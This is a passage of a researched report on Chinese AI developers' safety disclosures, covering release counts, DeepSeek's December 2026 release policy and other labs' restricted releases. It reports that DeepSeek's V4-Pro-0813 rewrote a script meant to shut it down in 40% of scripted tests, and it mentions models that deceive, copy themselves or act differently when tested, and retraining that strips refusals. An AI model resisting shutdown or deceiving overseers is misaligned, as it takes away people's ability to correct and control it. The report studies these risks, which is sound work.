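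Labenz had the impression that big, established companies are more inclined to do safety work than start-ups. Labenz wasn't sure why, but suggested that the big companies have more to lose, more money to spend or more mature habits. Labenz thinks the start-ups may reason that releasing another model adds little risk, because American models with the same abilities have already been public for a year without disaster.

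That reasoning works only while Chinese models trail American ones. It also treats a model that runs behind its developer's filters as equivalent to one that anyone can download and alter.

### Senior scientists in public

China's best-known AI scientists sound much more worried than the Moonshot technicians. In a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper on CnAISDA, Singer, Elmgren and Guest trace Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s.

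Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who teaches at Tsinghua, helped found the International Dialogues on AI Safety in 2023, which bring together leading Chinese and foreign scientists. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reports on the fifth meeting, held in London in April 2026, where Yao and the other participants signed a statement on AI-driven cyberattacks and biological misuse. They warned that within a year, groups with limited technical skill could have some of the attack methods that only states have now.

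Yi Zeng has gone further, telling the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction in both the short and the long term. Zeng also signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk. MIRI, an American nonprofit that studies extreme AI risks, includes the Security Council briefing in its collection of statements, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). As its title suggests, the collection is a selection of encouraging examples, so it can't show how common such views are.

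Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Lab, is best known for proposing the "AI-45° Law" in 2024. It holds that safety should improve as fast as capability, so that a graph of one against the other would rise at 45 degrees. A company could endorse this principle without knowing which results should stop a release, because it sets no threshold.

Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* says that prominent people in China generally avoid contradicting the Communist Party and sometimes repeat a message on instruction. They can speak fairly freely where the leadership hasn't settled on a view, so what they say there is some evidence of what they think. Logogram considers it unlikely that scientists' warnings about AI are a show for foreigners, because most of the ones it cites come from Chinese-language platforms and speeches to Chinese audiences. Some scientists may still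 be talking about safety mainly to look farsighted.

Two of these scientists have expressed concern about AI's risks, but their institutions, both state-backed, differ in how much safety research they do. Zhou's lab is one of the most active in China on AI safety and has done much of the country's best work on dangerous-capability tests. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, was writing about machines that surpass the human brain as early as 2015, signed the 2023 pause letter, and has called for as much investment in handling AI's risks as in developing it. Yet his academy has not been a major producer of safety research, according to Logogram.

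### Papers and job postings

Research is better evidence of commitment than a speech because it takes money and staff time. According to the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Concordia AI's database of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety shows an increase from a couple of papers a month in 2023 to between 50 and 60 a month by mid-2026. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, guesses that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred a month. Growth in AI publishing overall may explain some of the Chinese increase, but probably not all of it, because the increase is more than tenfold.

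The papers cover some of the same dangers as the pledges and official guidance, such as AI systems that copy themselves and models that behave differently when they detect a test. But universities produce most of China's safety research, although companies do some of it and collaborate on more. A professor's paper on deceptive models doesn't show whether Alibaba checked its latest Qwen model for deception before releasing it. The number of papers does show that China has people who could run such tests, which makes it harder for a company to claim that it lacks the expertise.

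Hiring would be more direct evidence of what the companies do than surveys and interviews. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026), written for the American research group Epoch AI, covers openings at DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. It lists which of the six companies were hiring in eight areas, including coding agents, robotics, voice and role-play. Safety is not one of the eight, and the article doesn't discuss hiring for it.

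Wu and colleagues were studying business strategy, and their categories don't show how many of the postings mention red-teaming or alignment. These companies may therefore still be hiring safety staff. Someone could search the same postings for those words, but the search would miss any safety work that a company gives to its existing security team or to engineers with other job titles.

The study also gives some evidence of how senior the people building the models are. Chinese postings required 1.6 years of experience on average, and American ones 5.5. Part of that gap comes from counting some postings as requiring no experience. Among postings that gave an explicit figure, the Chinese average was 3.4 years. The lower Chinese figures fit Lambert's finding that students made up a large proportion of the core contributors at the labs. They also fit Xu's description of interns in their mid-20s,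 most of them PhD students, who stay for a year or two with full access to data and computing power.

### Who decides on a release

An intern with that much access could run a dangerous-capability test, but probably couldn't hold back a model that failed it. The same is true of the students whom Corvino and Li surveyed, and of most of the academics in the international surveys. Yao, Zeng and Zhou have far more influence, including on government policy, but they don't run the companies that release Qwen or Kimi. After visiting the labs, China Chatbot's writer doubted that senior academics such as Yao speak for the businesses driving the technology.

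In this evidence, only the unnamed executives Labenz met plausibly decide on releases or advise those who do. They said they cared about catastrophic risk, but they were speaking to a visiting podcaster, and he reports no test results or delayed launches that would support what they said.

The researchers asked about attitudes and not about what lab staff had tested, so none of the surveys shows whether the labs' safety practice matches their commitments.

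Worried researchers don't make companies cautious outside China either. In interviews by Field and colleagues, 20 of 25 researchers named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. Seven of the 25 worked at leading American labs, and four more had previously done so. Meanwhile, OpenAI has made building automated researchers a priority.

Similarly, the Moonshot technicians' low opinion of safety research does not show that Moonshot releases its models untested. A company may run tests to satisfy a regulator, a large customer or its own lawyers, even if its engineers consider the tests pointless.

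## How many model releases came with published safety results

Nine leading Chinese developers published safety results for about one in 28 of the models they released between 2021 and September 2026. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reported this in its newsletter in October 2026. In 2025, Concordia AI counted companies instead of models and found that three of 13 published safety results. Both counts can be right, because a company that publishes results for its main model may release dozens of others without any.

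### The SemiAnalysis review

The nine developers were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. SemiAnalysis found 857 models they released by 15 September 2026. Arab48, an Arabic news site, reports that 741 of these were meant for products and 116 were research models. The reviewers recorded each model's release date and license, and whether its weights were available. They then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for safety results.

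| What the reviewers found | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| – available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| – published after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| – timing not reported | 6 | 0.7% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |
| Neither of these | 13 | 1.5% |

SemiAnalysis counted a result only if it concerned a named model and included a figure or a substantive finding. The result could cover harmful output, toxicity, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities or resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). General claims that a company had evaluated a model or trained it to be safe did not count, according to a Reuters story in The Indian Express.

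This rule excludes, for example, DeepSeek's public document on how it trains its models. DeepSeek says there that it runs safety evaluations and red-teaming and is developing internal systems to manage risk. These claims may be true, but readers can't match them to a result for a particular model. The rule would probably exclude the 43 practices that 18 companies disclosed in July 2025 for the same reason. It would probably also exclude most of CAICT's results for 15 Chinese models, which ChinAI covered, because CAICT left out most of the models' names.

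This rule is stricter than the AIIA Commitments, which let a company meet its duty of transparency by describing a model's limits and risks in words. A release can therefore satisfy the pledge and still be one of the 813, so the 3.6% is not the share of releases for which companies kept their promises. The total also includes almost four years of models from before the pledge existed, and models from Moonshot and StepFun, which never signed it.

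### The releases that don't add up

The 31 releases with a result and the 813 without a disclosure leave 13 of the 857 releases unaccounted for. News reports on the review don't explain these 13, and they describe the 813 in slightly different ways. Reuters describes the 813 as releases for which the reviewers found no safety disclosure at all. If that is accurate, the other 13 probably came with a disclosure too vague to count, such as a sentence saying that the company had evaluated the model.

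SecurityLab, a Russian cybersecurity news site, instead describes the 813 as releases with no published test results. In that case, the 813 would already include releases with only vague claims, and the 13 are more likely to be borderline cases, such as a result that the reviewers couldn't match to one version of a model. This second explanation seems a little more plausible, because general claims about safety training are common in technical reports, so 13 would be surprisingly few. Either way, the 13 have little effect on the outcome, since counting all of them would have raised the share only to 5.1%.

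The timing data also has a gap. SecurityLab reports that nine of the 31 results came out at or before the model's launch and 16 came out after it, which leaves six without a reported timing. SemiAnalysis may have been unable to date them. If all six were available at launch, the launch figure would rise from 1.1% to 1.8%.

For the 16 late results, the median delay was 42 days and the longest was 349. A late result can still help a business decide whether to build on a model, but it is much less useful as a safeguard when the weights are open, because the developer can't take them back. It also doesn't show that the company tested before release, as signatories of the AIIA pledge promised to do, because the staff may have run the test after release.

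These companies made 857 releases over the whole period, an average of about one every three weeks per company. At that rate, a developer would have released about two more models while its customers waited for the median late result. The pace in 2026 was probably faster, since the average includes the slower early years.

### What the published results covered

Few of the results concerned severe harm. According to SecurityLab, only four of the nine documents available at launch covered behavioral safety. SecurityLab doesn't define the term, but presumably means how a model responds to users. Only three documents included tests of whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. At least two of the nine must therefore have covered something else, perhaps privacy.

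SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with public tests covering all three of cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. Z.ai came closest to a proper assessment of dangerous capabilities, with GLM-5.3.

That finding is more informative than the 3.6% because it concerns the models most likely to cause severe harm and isn't affected by how many minor models are in the total. But it depends on which models SemiAnalysis considered to be at the frontier, and on requiring all three kinds of test. A developer that published excellent work on cyberattacks and biology but nothing on loss of control would not have met that requirement.

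No safety results were published for 93% of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. SecurityLab calls this the most noticeable gap, but the share for all releases was slightly higher, at least 94.9%. Reasoning models are mostly recent, so the difference may reflect a small improvement over time. Companies don't seem to have been more secretive about reasoning models than about other models, though there is good reason to worry more about them because they tend to be more capable.

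### Counting companies instead

Concordia AI's 2025 edition of *State of AI Safety in China* covered 13 companies. Nine of them had published technical reports, and three of those reports included safety results. None of the three gave results on severe misuse or loss of control.

In Concordia AI's review, 23% of the companies had published safety results, or a third of those with a technical report. Both figures are much higher than SemiAnalysis's 3.6%, mainly because Concordia AI counts each company once, however many models it releases. The companies in the SemiAnalysis review averaged 95 releases each. A company that published a result for one of 95 releases would count as one of Concordia AI's three disclosing companies but would add only about a tenth of a percentage point to SemiAnalysis's share. In principle, three companies could account for all 31 results SemiAnalysis found.

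The two counts also differ in the companies, dates and documents they cover, so one can't be used to check the other. Concordia AI's figures are for technical reports, while SemiAnalysis also searched model cards and launch notes and had at least nine more months of releases to look at.

Chinese labs' publication of dangerous-capability tests has probably increased a little from almost nothing, though the comparison is rough. Concordia AI found no results on severe misuse in 2025, and by September 2026 SemiAnalysis had found three documents with tests of cyber or biological capabilities. At least one of these is new, because GLM-5.3 came out after Concordia AI's review. The others may have existed in 2025 in places Concordia AI didn't check.

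### One tested flagship and nine variants

SemiAnalysis did not apply a flagship's result to other sizes and versions of the same model. This choice can greatly change the figures.

An invented company, Larkfield, releases a family of models named Heron. It tests whether the largest one can help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and publishes the results on the day of release. That day it also releases four smaller sizes, two compressed copies that run on cheaper hardware, and versions for coding, long documents and interpreting images. It publishes no safety results for these nine. A second invented company, Marsh End, releases one model and publishes nothing about its safety.

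| Unit counted | Larkfield alone | Larkfield and Marsh End together |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with a result | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| Model families with a result | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| Releases with a result | 1 of 10 (10%) | 1 of 11 (9%) |

Larkfield could raise its share of releases with published safety results from 10% to 100% without any more testing by not releasing the nine variants. A rival that ran the same tests on one large model and released nothing else would also score 100%. SemiAnalysis warned against using its percentages to rank the companies by safety because the companies differ in how they name and divide their versions.

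Whether a flagship's result should cover a variant depends on the variant. A compressed copy of Heron will usually behave much like the original, so readers can learn a lot about it from the original's results, although compression sometimes weakens a model's refusals. The smaller models are probably less able to help with an attack, but it may also be easier to get them to try.

The coding version is the most worrying because Larkfield trained it further on software, which may have made it better than the flagship at finding weaknesses in other people's systems. Relying on the flagship's cyberattack results could therefore falsely reassure people. Counting by family wrongly treats the coding version as tested, and counting by release is too harsh on the compressed copies because it treats them as complete unknowns. Larkfield could solve most of the problem by testing the coding version separately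 and explaining on each model card which of the flagship's results still apply and why.

The same arithmetic shows roughly how much the rule could change the real figures. If each of the 31 models with a result had nine untested variants, as Heron does, and every result carried over to all of them, 310 of the 857 releases would have a result. That is 36%, ten times the published figure. But even on this very generous assumption, only 90 of the 857, or about 11%, would have had a published safety result at launch.

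### Which models belong in the total

The total includes models that few people would expect to come with a safety report. Some date from 2021, before ChatGPT, when tests for dangerous capabilities hardly existed anywhere. Some of the 116 research models may never have reached ordinary users.

Excluding research models would raise the share to 4.2% at most, and only if all 31 results were for product models. Excluding models released before the AIIA pledge of December 2024 could make a larger difference. If half of the 857 releases came before the pledge and none of those had a result, the share since the pledge would be about 7%, which is twice the published figure but still low.

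Which releases to count depends on the question. To judge whether companies kept the AIIA pledge, a reviewer should count only signatories' releases from December 2024 onward, including updates to existing models, because the signatories promised to test those too. For severe risks, it makes more sense to count only the most capable models and to record separately whether their weights are open. A regulator worried about everyday harm might weight each model by its number of users, so that a popular chatbot counts for more than a compressed copy with few downloads. SemiAnalysis recorded dates and whether weights were available, so it could produce some of these figures from its existing data.

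### Missed documents and thin results

SemiAnalysis limits its findings to the materials its reviewers checked. They may have missed a result in an academic paper, a Chinese web page that a company later took down, or a notice from a testing body. For example, ChinAI reported that CAICT said it would issue certificates and publicize results after its tests in June and July 2026. Reviewers could easily miss a result that appeared only in such a notice.

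The share of releases with a safety result at launch would reach 10% only if the reviewers had overlooked results for 77 models, over eight times as many as they found. That seems unlikely for documents that developers wanted the public to read.

A more serious weakness is that results of very different value count the same. A report describing months of testing by biologists and hackers, what the model could and couldn't do, and what the company changed as a result would add one release to the 31. So would a single toxicity score from a public benchmark. There is no widely used standard for reporting dangerous-capability tests when a model comes out, so even two long reports may be hard to compare.

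Some of the 31 results may not concern severe risks, or even safety as most foreign readers understand it. A figure for how often a model refuses harmful requests could meet SemiAnalysis's rule, and in China those requests may include forbidden political questions. News reports on the review don't describe the 31 results in enough detail to show whether any are of this kind.

The count would also be easy to game if governments or customers started using it as a target. A developer could add one automated toxicity score to every model card, with almost no effort, and move from near zero to 100% while learning nothing about whether its models help people build weapons. Scoring what the tests covered and how thoroughly the developer described them would be better, but it requires more judgment than counting, so the scores would be easier to dispute.

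### No matching American figure

SemiAnalysis did not publish a comparable count for American developers. According to the Reuters story, leading American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published system cards or similar documents for some of their most important models. This is good evidence that they disclose more about their flagship models than Chinese developers do, but it doesn't show what share of all their releases came with published safety results.

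A fair comparison would apply the same rule to every American release since 2021, including small models, specialized versions and research projects. For Google, that would include every size of its open Gemma models as well as the flagship Gemini models. The American share would probably be higher than 3.6%, because the leading companies regularly publish system cards, but it could be well below 100%. An easier comparison would cover only each company's most capable model of the past year, and check whether test results for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control were public on the day it came out.

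Without such a comparison, the review supports a claim about what Chinese developers disclose, not about how careful they are. Baptista's Reuters report lists among its main points that SemiAnalysis assessed whether companies published results, not whether they tested internally. SecurityLab makes the same point but headlines its article with the claim that China has thrown out safety rules to beat Silicon Valley.

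SemiAnalysis used the count in a broader argument that China's safety rules do more to control services already in use than to slow the development and release of advanced models. It also cited a state plan for new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The low rate of publication fits that argument, but a government could push for rapid adoption and still require developers to publish their tests. Such a rule would delay a company far less than a pause would, particularly if its staff had already run the tests.

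## DeepSeek's published safety record and its December 2026 release policy

For almost two years after R1 made DeepSeek famous, reviewers found very little that the company had published about severe risks. Within eight days in late 2026, an outside group published an assessment of DeepSeek's flagship model, and DeepSeek published rules for deciding when a model is too risky to release with open weights. In those rules, DeepSeek also promises to publish a summary of test results with every release, much more than it promised in the AIIA Commitments.

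| Release | Published safety results | Delay after release | Main risks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, January 2025 | DeepSeek's own tests, in *Nature* | About eight months | Harmful answers, bias, jailbreaks |
| V3.2, December 2025 | None in the system card | – | – |
| V4-Pro-0813, August 2026 | Outside assessment that DeepSeek paid for | 104 days | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, loss of control |

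### R1 and the Nature paper

The paper DeepSeek posted with R1 was about reasoning. It mentioned safety training mainly to explain a lower score on a Chinese benchmark of factual questions, some of which R1 had refused to answer because of that training. The paper did not report how often R1 refused dangerous requests.

In September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper with fuller safety results. DeepSeek's researchers compared R1 with other leading models on public safety benchmarks and on 1,120 test questions of their own. They rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They rated its safety much higher when DeepSeek's external risk-control system was added.

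The risk-control system is separate from the model. It checks conversations against a list of keywords and passes suspicious ones to another DeepSeek model for review. The researchers found R1 relatively unsafe on the company's own questions with this system switched off. DeepSeek's app includes the system but the downloadable weights do not, so the worse results without it are the relevant ones for an open release.

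These tests mostly checked whether R1 gives harmful or biased answers. They don't show how much R1 would help a novice make a biological weapon, or whether R1 could escape human control.

On its public page about its training methods, DeepSeek also warns at length about hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact). The page lists privacy, copyright, data security, content safety, bias and discrimination as misuse concerns, but not weapons or cyberattacks. It probably satisfies the AIIA duty to describe a model's limits and risks.

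### The criticism of V3.2

DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025 and described it as competitive with the best American models, though slightly behind them. In Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, Shakeel Hashim pointed out that the system card didn't mention any pre-release safety testing. He wrote that DeepSeek did not appear to have done any, but acknowledged that it might have run tests and not published them.

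Hashim thought V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but worried that some later model will be, and that a developer who doesn't test it won't notice until the weights are public. Hashim gave the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. People discovered only after its release that it could produce child sexual abuse material, and copies still circulate although the original was eventually taken down.

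Hashim also argued that the silence was politically harmful because it gives American companies an excuse to cut corners on safety, since a dangerous model may come out anyway, and strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China. Both effects depend on what foreigners believe about DeepSeek's testing, so DeepSeek could have reduced them by publishing results it already had.

The article ends by referring to DeepSeek's "apparent negligence", but the lack of safety test results in a system card is not enough evidence for that. If DeepSeek ran tests without publishing the results, it still kept its AIIA promise to red-team the model.

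Hashim's article includes no response from DeepSeek, and the general claims about testing on DeepSeek's page don't mention V3.2. However, DIGITIMES reports that unnamed sources told the South China Morning Post that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks. The evaluation's scope and timing are unknown, and attempts to get a comment from DeepSeek failed. This account makes it somewhat more likely that DeepSeek did some testing of this kind, but it doesn't show whether DeepSeek did any before releasing V3.2.

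### V4 and the commissioned assessment

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that DeepSeek put the model three to six months behind the leaders. DeepSeek released the finished version of the larger V4 model, V4-Pro-0813, on 13 August. The SemiAnalysis review implies that in mid-September V4 still lacked public tests for at least one of cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control.

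Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covered all of them in November. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the assessment. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, and says that DeepSeek did not review, change or veto the findings and that the fee didn't depend on them. Those are good terms because they make it harder for DeepSeek to suppress a bad result, though an evaluator may still have reason to be lenient if it hopes for more work.

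The researchers reported that, without added guardrails, the model rewrote a script meant to shut it down in 40% of the relevant tests (Faisal, 2026, *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*). They stressed that this happened in scripted tests, not in ordinary use. According to Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*, they found that the model had only a limited ability to copy itself or deceive its makers, and that its safety had improved substantially since the April version. They also warned that people with enough technical skill could get around those improvements by altering the weights.

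Concordia AI judged V4-Pro's dangerous abilities to be below those of the leading closed and open models in all five risk areas, according to Techkoll's *Deepseek lät externt bolag testa om flaggskeppet V4 Pro kan undkomma* (2026). This is reassuring, but it came more than three months after the model became available for anyone to download.

DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September and updated it on 17 October, according to 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】機構：DeepSeek新模型安全表現改善，惟仍存失控越權風險* (2026). Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, tested the update without funding or special access from DeepSeek.

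### What the December policy requires

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published its "AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary" in the transparency center on its website. The 12-page document summarizes an internal framework. It is the kind of safety framework that signatories of the Seoul Commitments promised, although DeepSeek never signed them.

DeepSeek's release policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. According to *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026), DeepSeek defines loss of control as a state in which humans can no longer reliably guide, modify or shut down a model. The definition includes deception, self-copying, seeking power, and building or improving AI systems without human direction.

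Before a release, DeepSeek's staff must answer three questions in each area: what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek distinguishes ability from inclination. A model may be able to deceive people without having any tendency to do so.

Staff then place the model in one of three levels by comparing it with the strongest models that anyone can download and with the world's leading models that companies offer only through controlled access, most of which are closed.

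| Level in a risk area | How the model compares | What DeepSeek requires before releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | The applicable safety assessments |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open model, but below the leading controlled-access models | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without service filters, committee approval, and consideration of a staged release |
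| L3 | At or above the leading controlled-access models | A red-line analysis that finds a safety margin, which DeepSeek records internally, and committee approval |

In a red-line analysis, staff compare the risk that remains after safeguards with the most risk DeepSeek will accept. The difference is the safety margin. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company will not proceed with that release. It can then delay, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

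程 (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that, for L2 models, DeepSeek prefers safeguards that still work after release. This rules out relying on the kind of filter that made R1 look much safer in the *Nature* paper. It favors measures such as removing dangerous material from the training data, though someone with the weights and the right documents could train some of the knowledge back in.

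The committee that approves L2 and L3 weights has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Members come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. DeepSeek may invite outside experts when it thinks they are needed. The committee carries out the policy and also supervises it, and some of its members are presumably responsible for launching products.

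#### Tests without filters, and two separate decisions

DeepSeek will switch off its service filters when it tests models intended for open release. 程 lists this as a condition for L2, while 刘 writes that it applies to every model planned for open release. 刘's broader version makes more sense, because the filters aren't released with the weights at any level.

Testing the model with its filters off shows how it behaves as downloaded, but an attacker may also retrain it to stop refusing. News accounts of the policy don't mention any test on a model altered in this way. Without one, DeepSeek could find that a model refuses to help with an attack when a week of further training would make it cooperate. The most useful test for an open release would therefore measure what the model can do with both its filters and its refusals removed.

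DeepSeek will also decide separately whether to publish a model's weights and whether to offer it online. Approval for its website or its API (the connection through which other companies' software uses a model) doesn't cover publishing the weights (Exame, 2026). This is sensible, because DeepSeek can watch for abuse on its own servers, block users and fix faults. But a model too risky to release for download could still reach many people through a chatbot, with filters as the main protection.

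### A model that trails overall but leads in cyber ability

DeepSeek grades a model separately in each risk area instead of setting its level by overall ranking, so a mediocre model with one dangerous strength should still get a high grade in that area. Since a company can't publish only the harmless part of a set of weights, the highest grade will normally determine what happens to the whole model.

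V4-Pro-0813 is close to a real example, although DeepSeek released it before publishing the policy. it-daily's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* describes the model's performance on general benchmarks as mixed but its detection of security weaknesses as impressive. OhmyNews' *딥시크, AI에이전트 시대의 룰메이커가 될 것인가* compares the model's scores with those of Anthropic's closed model Fable 5.

| Benchmark | What it tests | V4-Pro-0813 | Fable 5 |
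|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | Difficult knowledge and reasoning | 60.0 | 63.0 |
| DeepSWE | Professional software engineering | 62.7 | 70.0 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | Work in a computer's command line | 87.9 | 88.0 |
| CyberGym | Reproducing security flaws in real software | 83.3 | 83.1 |

If CyberGym results determined the cyber grade and Fable 5 were one of the reference models, V4-Pro-0813 would be graded L3. DeepSeek would then have to keep the weights private unless it found a safety margin, even though the model trailed Fable 5 on the other three tests. A policy based on overall rankings might have allowed DeepSeek to release the weights.

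But Concordia AI placed the same model below the leading open models in cyber offense. On that evidence, the model would be L1, and DeepSeek could publish the weights without a red-line analysis or a committee vote. The choice of test could therefore move a model from the strictest level to the most lenient. The 0.2-point lead on CyberGym is too small to mean much, but even a tie would meet the policy's threshold of "at or above".

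Concordia AI's broader assessment is probably the better guide to the danger, since finding a flaw is only one step in a serious attack. But a developer that chose its tests after seeing the scores could still get nearly any grade it wanted. DeepSeek could prevent this by naming the tests and reference models in advance. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, committed to its benchmarks before evaluating V4 and found weaker results on a cyber benchmark that DeepSeek's technical report had left out.

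Safeguards on the reference model, Fable 5, may also distort the comparison. FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* labels its Fable 5 results "with fallback", which may mean that another model answered some requests that Fable 5 would not. If so, the scores could understate Fable 5's capabilities and make DeepSeek's model look closer to the frontier than it was.

#### When the comparison moves

The levels depend on what other companies have released, so a model's grade can fall without the model becoming any safer. For example, an unreleased DeepSeek model that is slightly better at cyberattacks than any open model is L2. If a rival then publishes the weights of a stronger model, DeepSeek's model becomes L1 and no longer needs a red-line analysis.

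A reasonable argument for this is that another model adds little to the danger if attackers can already download a better one. The argument is weaker if the new model is cheaper to run or easier to retrain, and it fails if the rival's release was a mistake. Several developers with the same rule could also release increasingly capable models, each pointing to the last release as proof that its own changes little.

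DeepSeek has partly allowed for this. 程 reports that its staff must record both how much risk a release adds and how much it contributes to the total. But the additional checks start at L2, so the cumulative figure may have little effect on how an L1 model is handled. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK AI Security Institute found the gap in cyber ability between open and closed models had shrunk during 2026. As the gap shrinks, L2 becomes a narrower band, and a small improvement could take a model from L1 almost straight to L3.

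### What an outsider could verify

DeepSeek's most useful new promise for outsiders is to publish a model card with every release of a general-purpose model. DeepSeek says it will use the card, or the technical report that may come with it, to confirm that staff assessed the model under the policy and to name the risk areas they covered. It will also summarize the results, including any from outside testers, and give the reasons for the release decision.

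If DeepSeek releases another general-purpose model without any of this, it will have broken its own published policy, which was not the case with V3.2. A vague model card will be harder to judge, because a one-sentence summary saying that the model passed could satisfy the policy.

| Promise | What an outsider could check | What only DeepSeek would know |
|---|---|---|
| Publish results and reasons | Whether the card contains them | The full results, and whether the summary is fair |
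| Grade each risk area | How the released model scores against public models | Which tests and reference models the staff used, unless the card names them |
| Test without service filters | How the downloaded model behaves | Whether staff ran the tests before release |
| Get committee approval | Very little | What the members saw and how they decided |
| Keep L3 weights private unless there is a safety margin | Whether the weights are public, and the reasons on the card | Where the red line is, how staff measured the risk, and how large the margin was |

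Once the weights are released, any competent laboratory can run cyber tests to see whether an L1 grade looks plausible. However, 程's list of the card's contents doesn't include the model's level, so outsiders may first have to guess which grade they are checking.

The safety margin is the hardest part to verify, and it matters most for the strongest models. According to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, DeepSeek writes that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgment and an emerging international discussion. That is honest, since there is no agreed measure of how much help with a cyberattack is too much, but it leaves DeepSeek's staff a lot of freedom.

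Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that DeepSeek's experts set the cyber red line at breaking into 10 of 50 simulated company networks, and a new model breaks into six, leaving a margin of four. If the experts then decide that 15 would be a more realistic limit, the margin grows to nine although the model is the same. Someone who could read only "we documented a safety margin" on the card would not know that the experts had raised the red line.

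DeepSeek could fix this without publishing attack methods, by publishing the red lines before testing begins and letting an outside evaluator read the internal record. Concordia AI's assessment tested the model from the outside, so it could judge what the model did but not how DeepSeek had decided to release it.

A decision to keep weights private would be nearly as hard to interpret. Inc. Russia points out that holding back the strongest models could make business customers more dependent on DeepSeek's cloud services. DeepSeek might therefore have a commercial reason to withhold a model but could cite its safety policy instead. 刘 raises the opposite worry, that DeepSeek may not enforce its rules when they conflict with its commercial interests.

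### Liang Wenfeng's promise of openness

In July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that open source was an unshakable principle and that even the most powerful models would be open. He also said that ByteDance had gained nothing from keeping its model closed. These remarks come from the Russian newspaper АиФ, which quoted Russian retellings, so the exact wording is uncertain.

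АиФ overstates the conflict when it describes Liang's promise as directly opposed to the December policy. In the policy, DeepSeek reaffirms its commitment to open weights and states that it isn't moving any model to closed source. It also writes that the question is rarely whether to release a model, and more often through which channel and on what conditions. For L1 models, and probably most L2 models, Liang's promise and the policy lead to the same result.

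Liang's reported promise would require DeepSeek to publish the weights of an L3 model that lacks a safety margin, but the release policy forbids it. DeepSeek's page on its models also conflicts with the policy, because it states without exceptions that the company publicly releases "all model weights". The company should correct that page. Otherwise, it will break its promise of openness if it follows the policy and withholds a dangerous model.

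The change since July is still an improvement for safety. Under an unconditional promise to open the strongest models, no test result could prevent a release. The policy at least gives staff a written reason to refuse one. But they will be refusing a founder who has reportedly told investors the opposite, and they could most easily satisfy both the founder and the policy by finding a safety margin every time.

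## Delayed, reduced and closed releases by Z.ai, Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba

Four other Chinese developers had limited their releases before DeepSeek published its policy. Between August and November 2026, Z.ai delayed the weights of a model good at finding security flaws, Moonshot and Tencent left hacking material out of their models' training, and Alibaba kept the weights of its new flagship model private. The Chinese government proposed export controls on AI during the same months, so the companies may have been preparing for a law, keeping a promise or protecting their business.

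| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| By 7 July | Chinese officials discuss limits on exporting advanced models with AI companies |
| 14 August | Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 online and delays its weights |
| 28 August | Z.ai publishes the weights |
| 16 October | Two ministries publish draft export controls |
| 24 October | Moonshot launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with reduced hacking ability |
| 4 November | Tencent launches Hy4 with limited cybersecurity training |
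| 16 November | Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without its weights |

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai first offered GLM-5.3 through its own coding products and its API. It said it would publish the weights about two weeks later, after more safety testing and work on the model's safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to Wagner's knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously cited safety publicly as its reason for delaying open weights (Baptista and Chen).

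Z.ai had good reason to be careful with GLM-5.3. It had trained the model to find security flaws by having it practice in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The scores Z.ai published at launch, some of which appear in My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*, were far above GLM-5.2's. Z.ai also compared the model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organizations.

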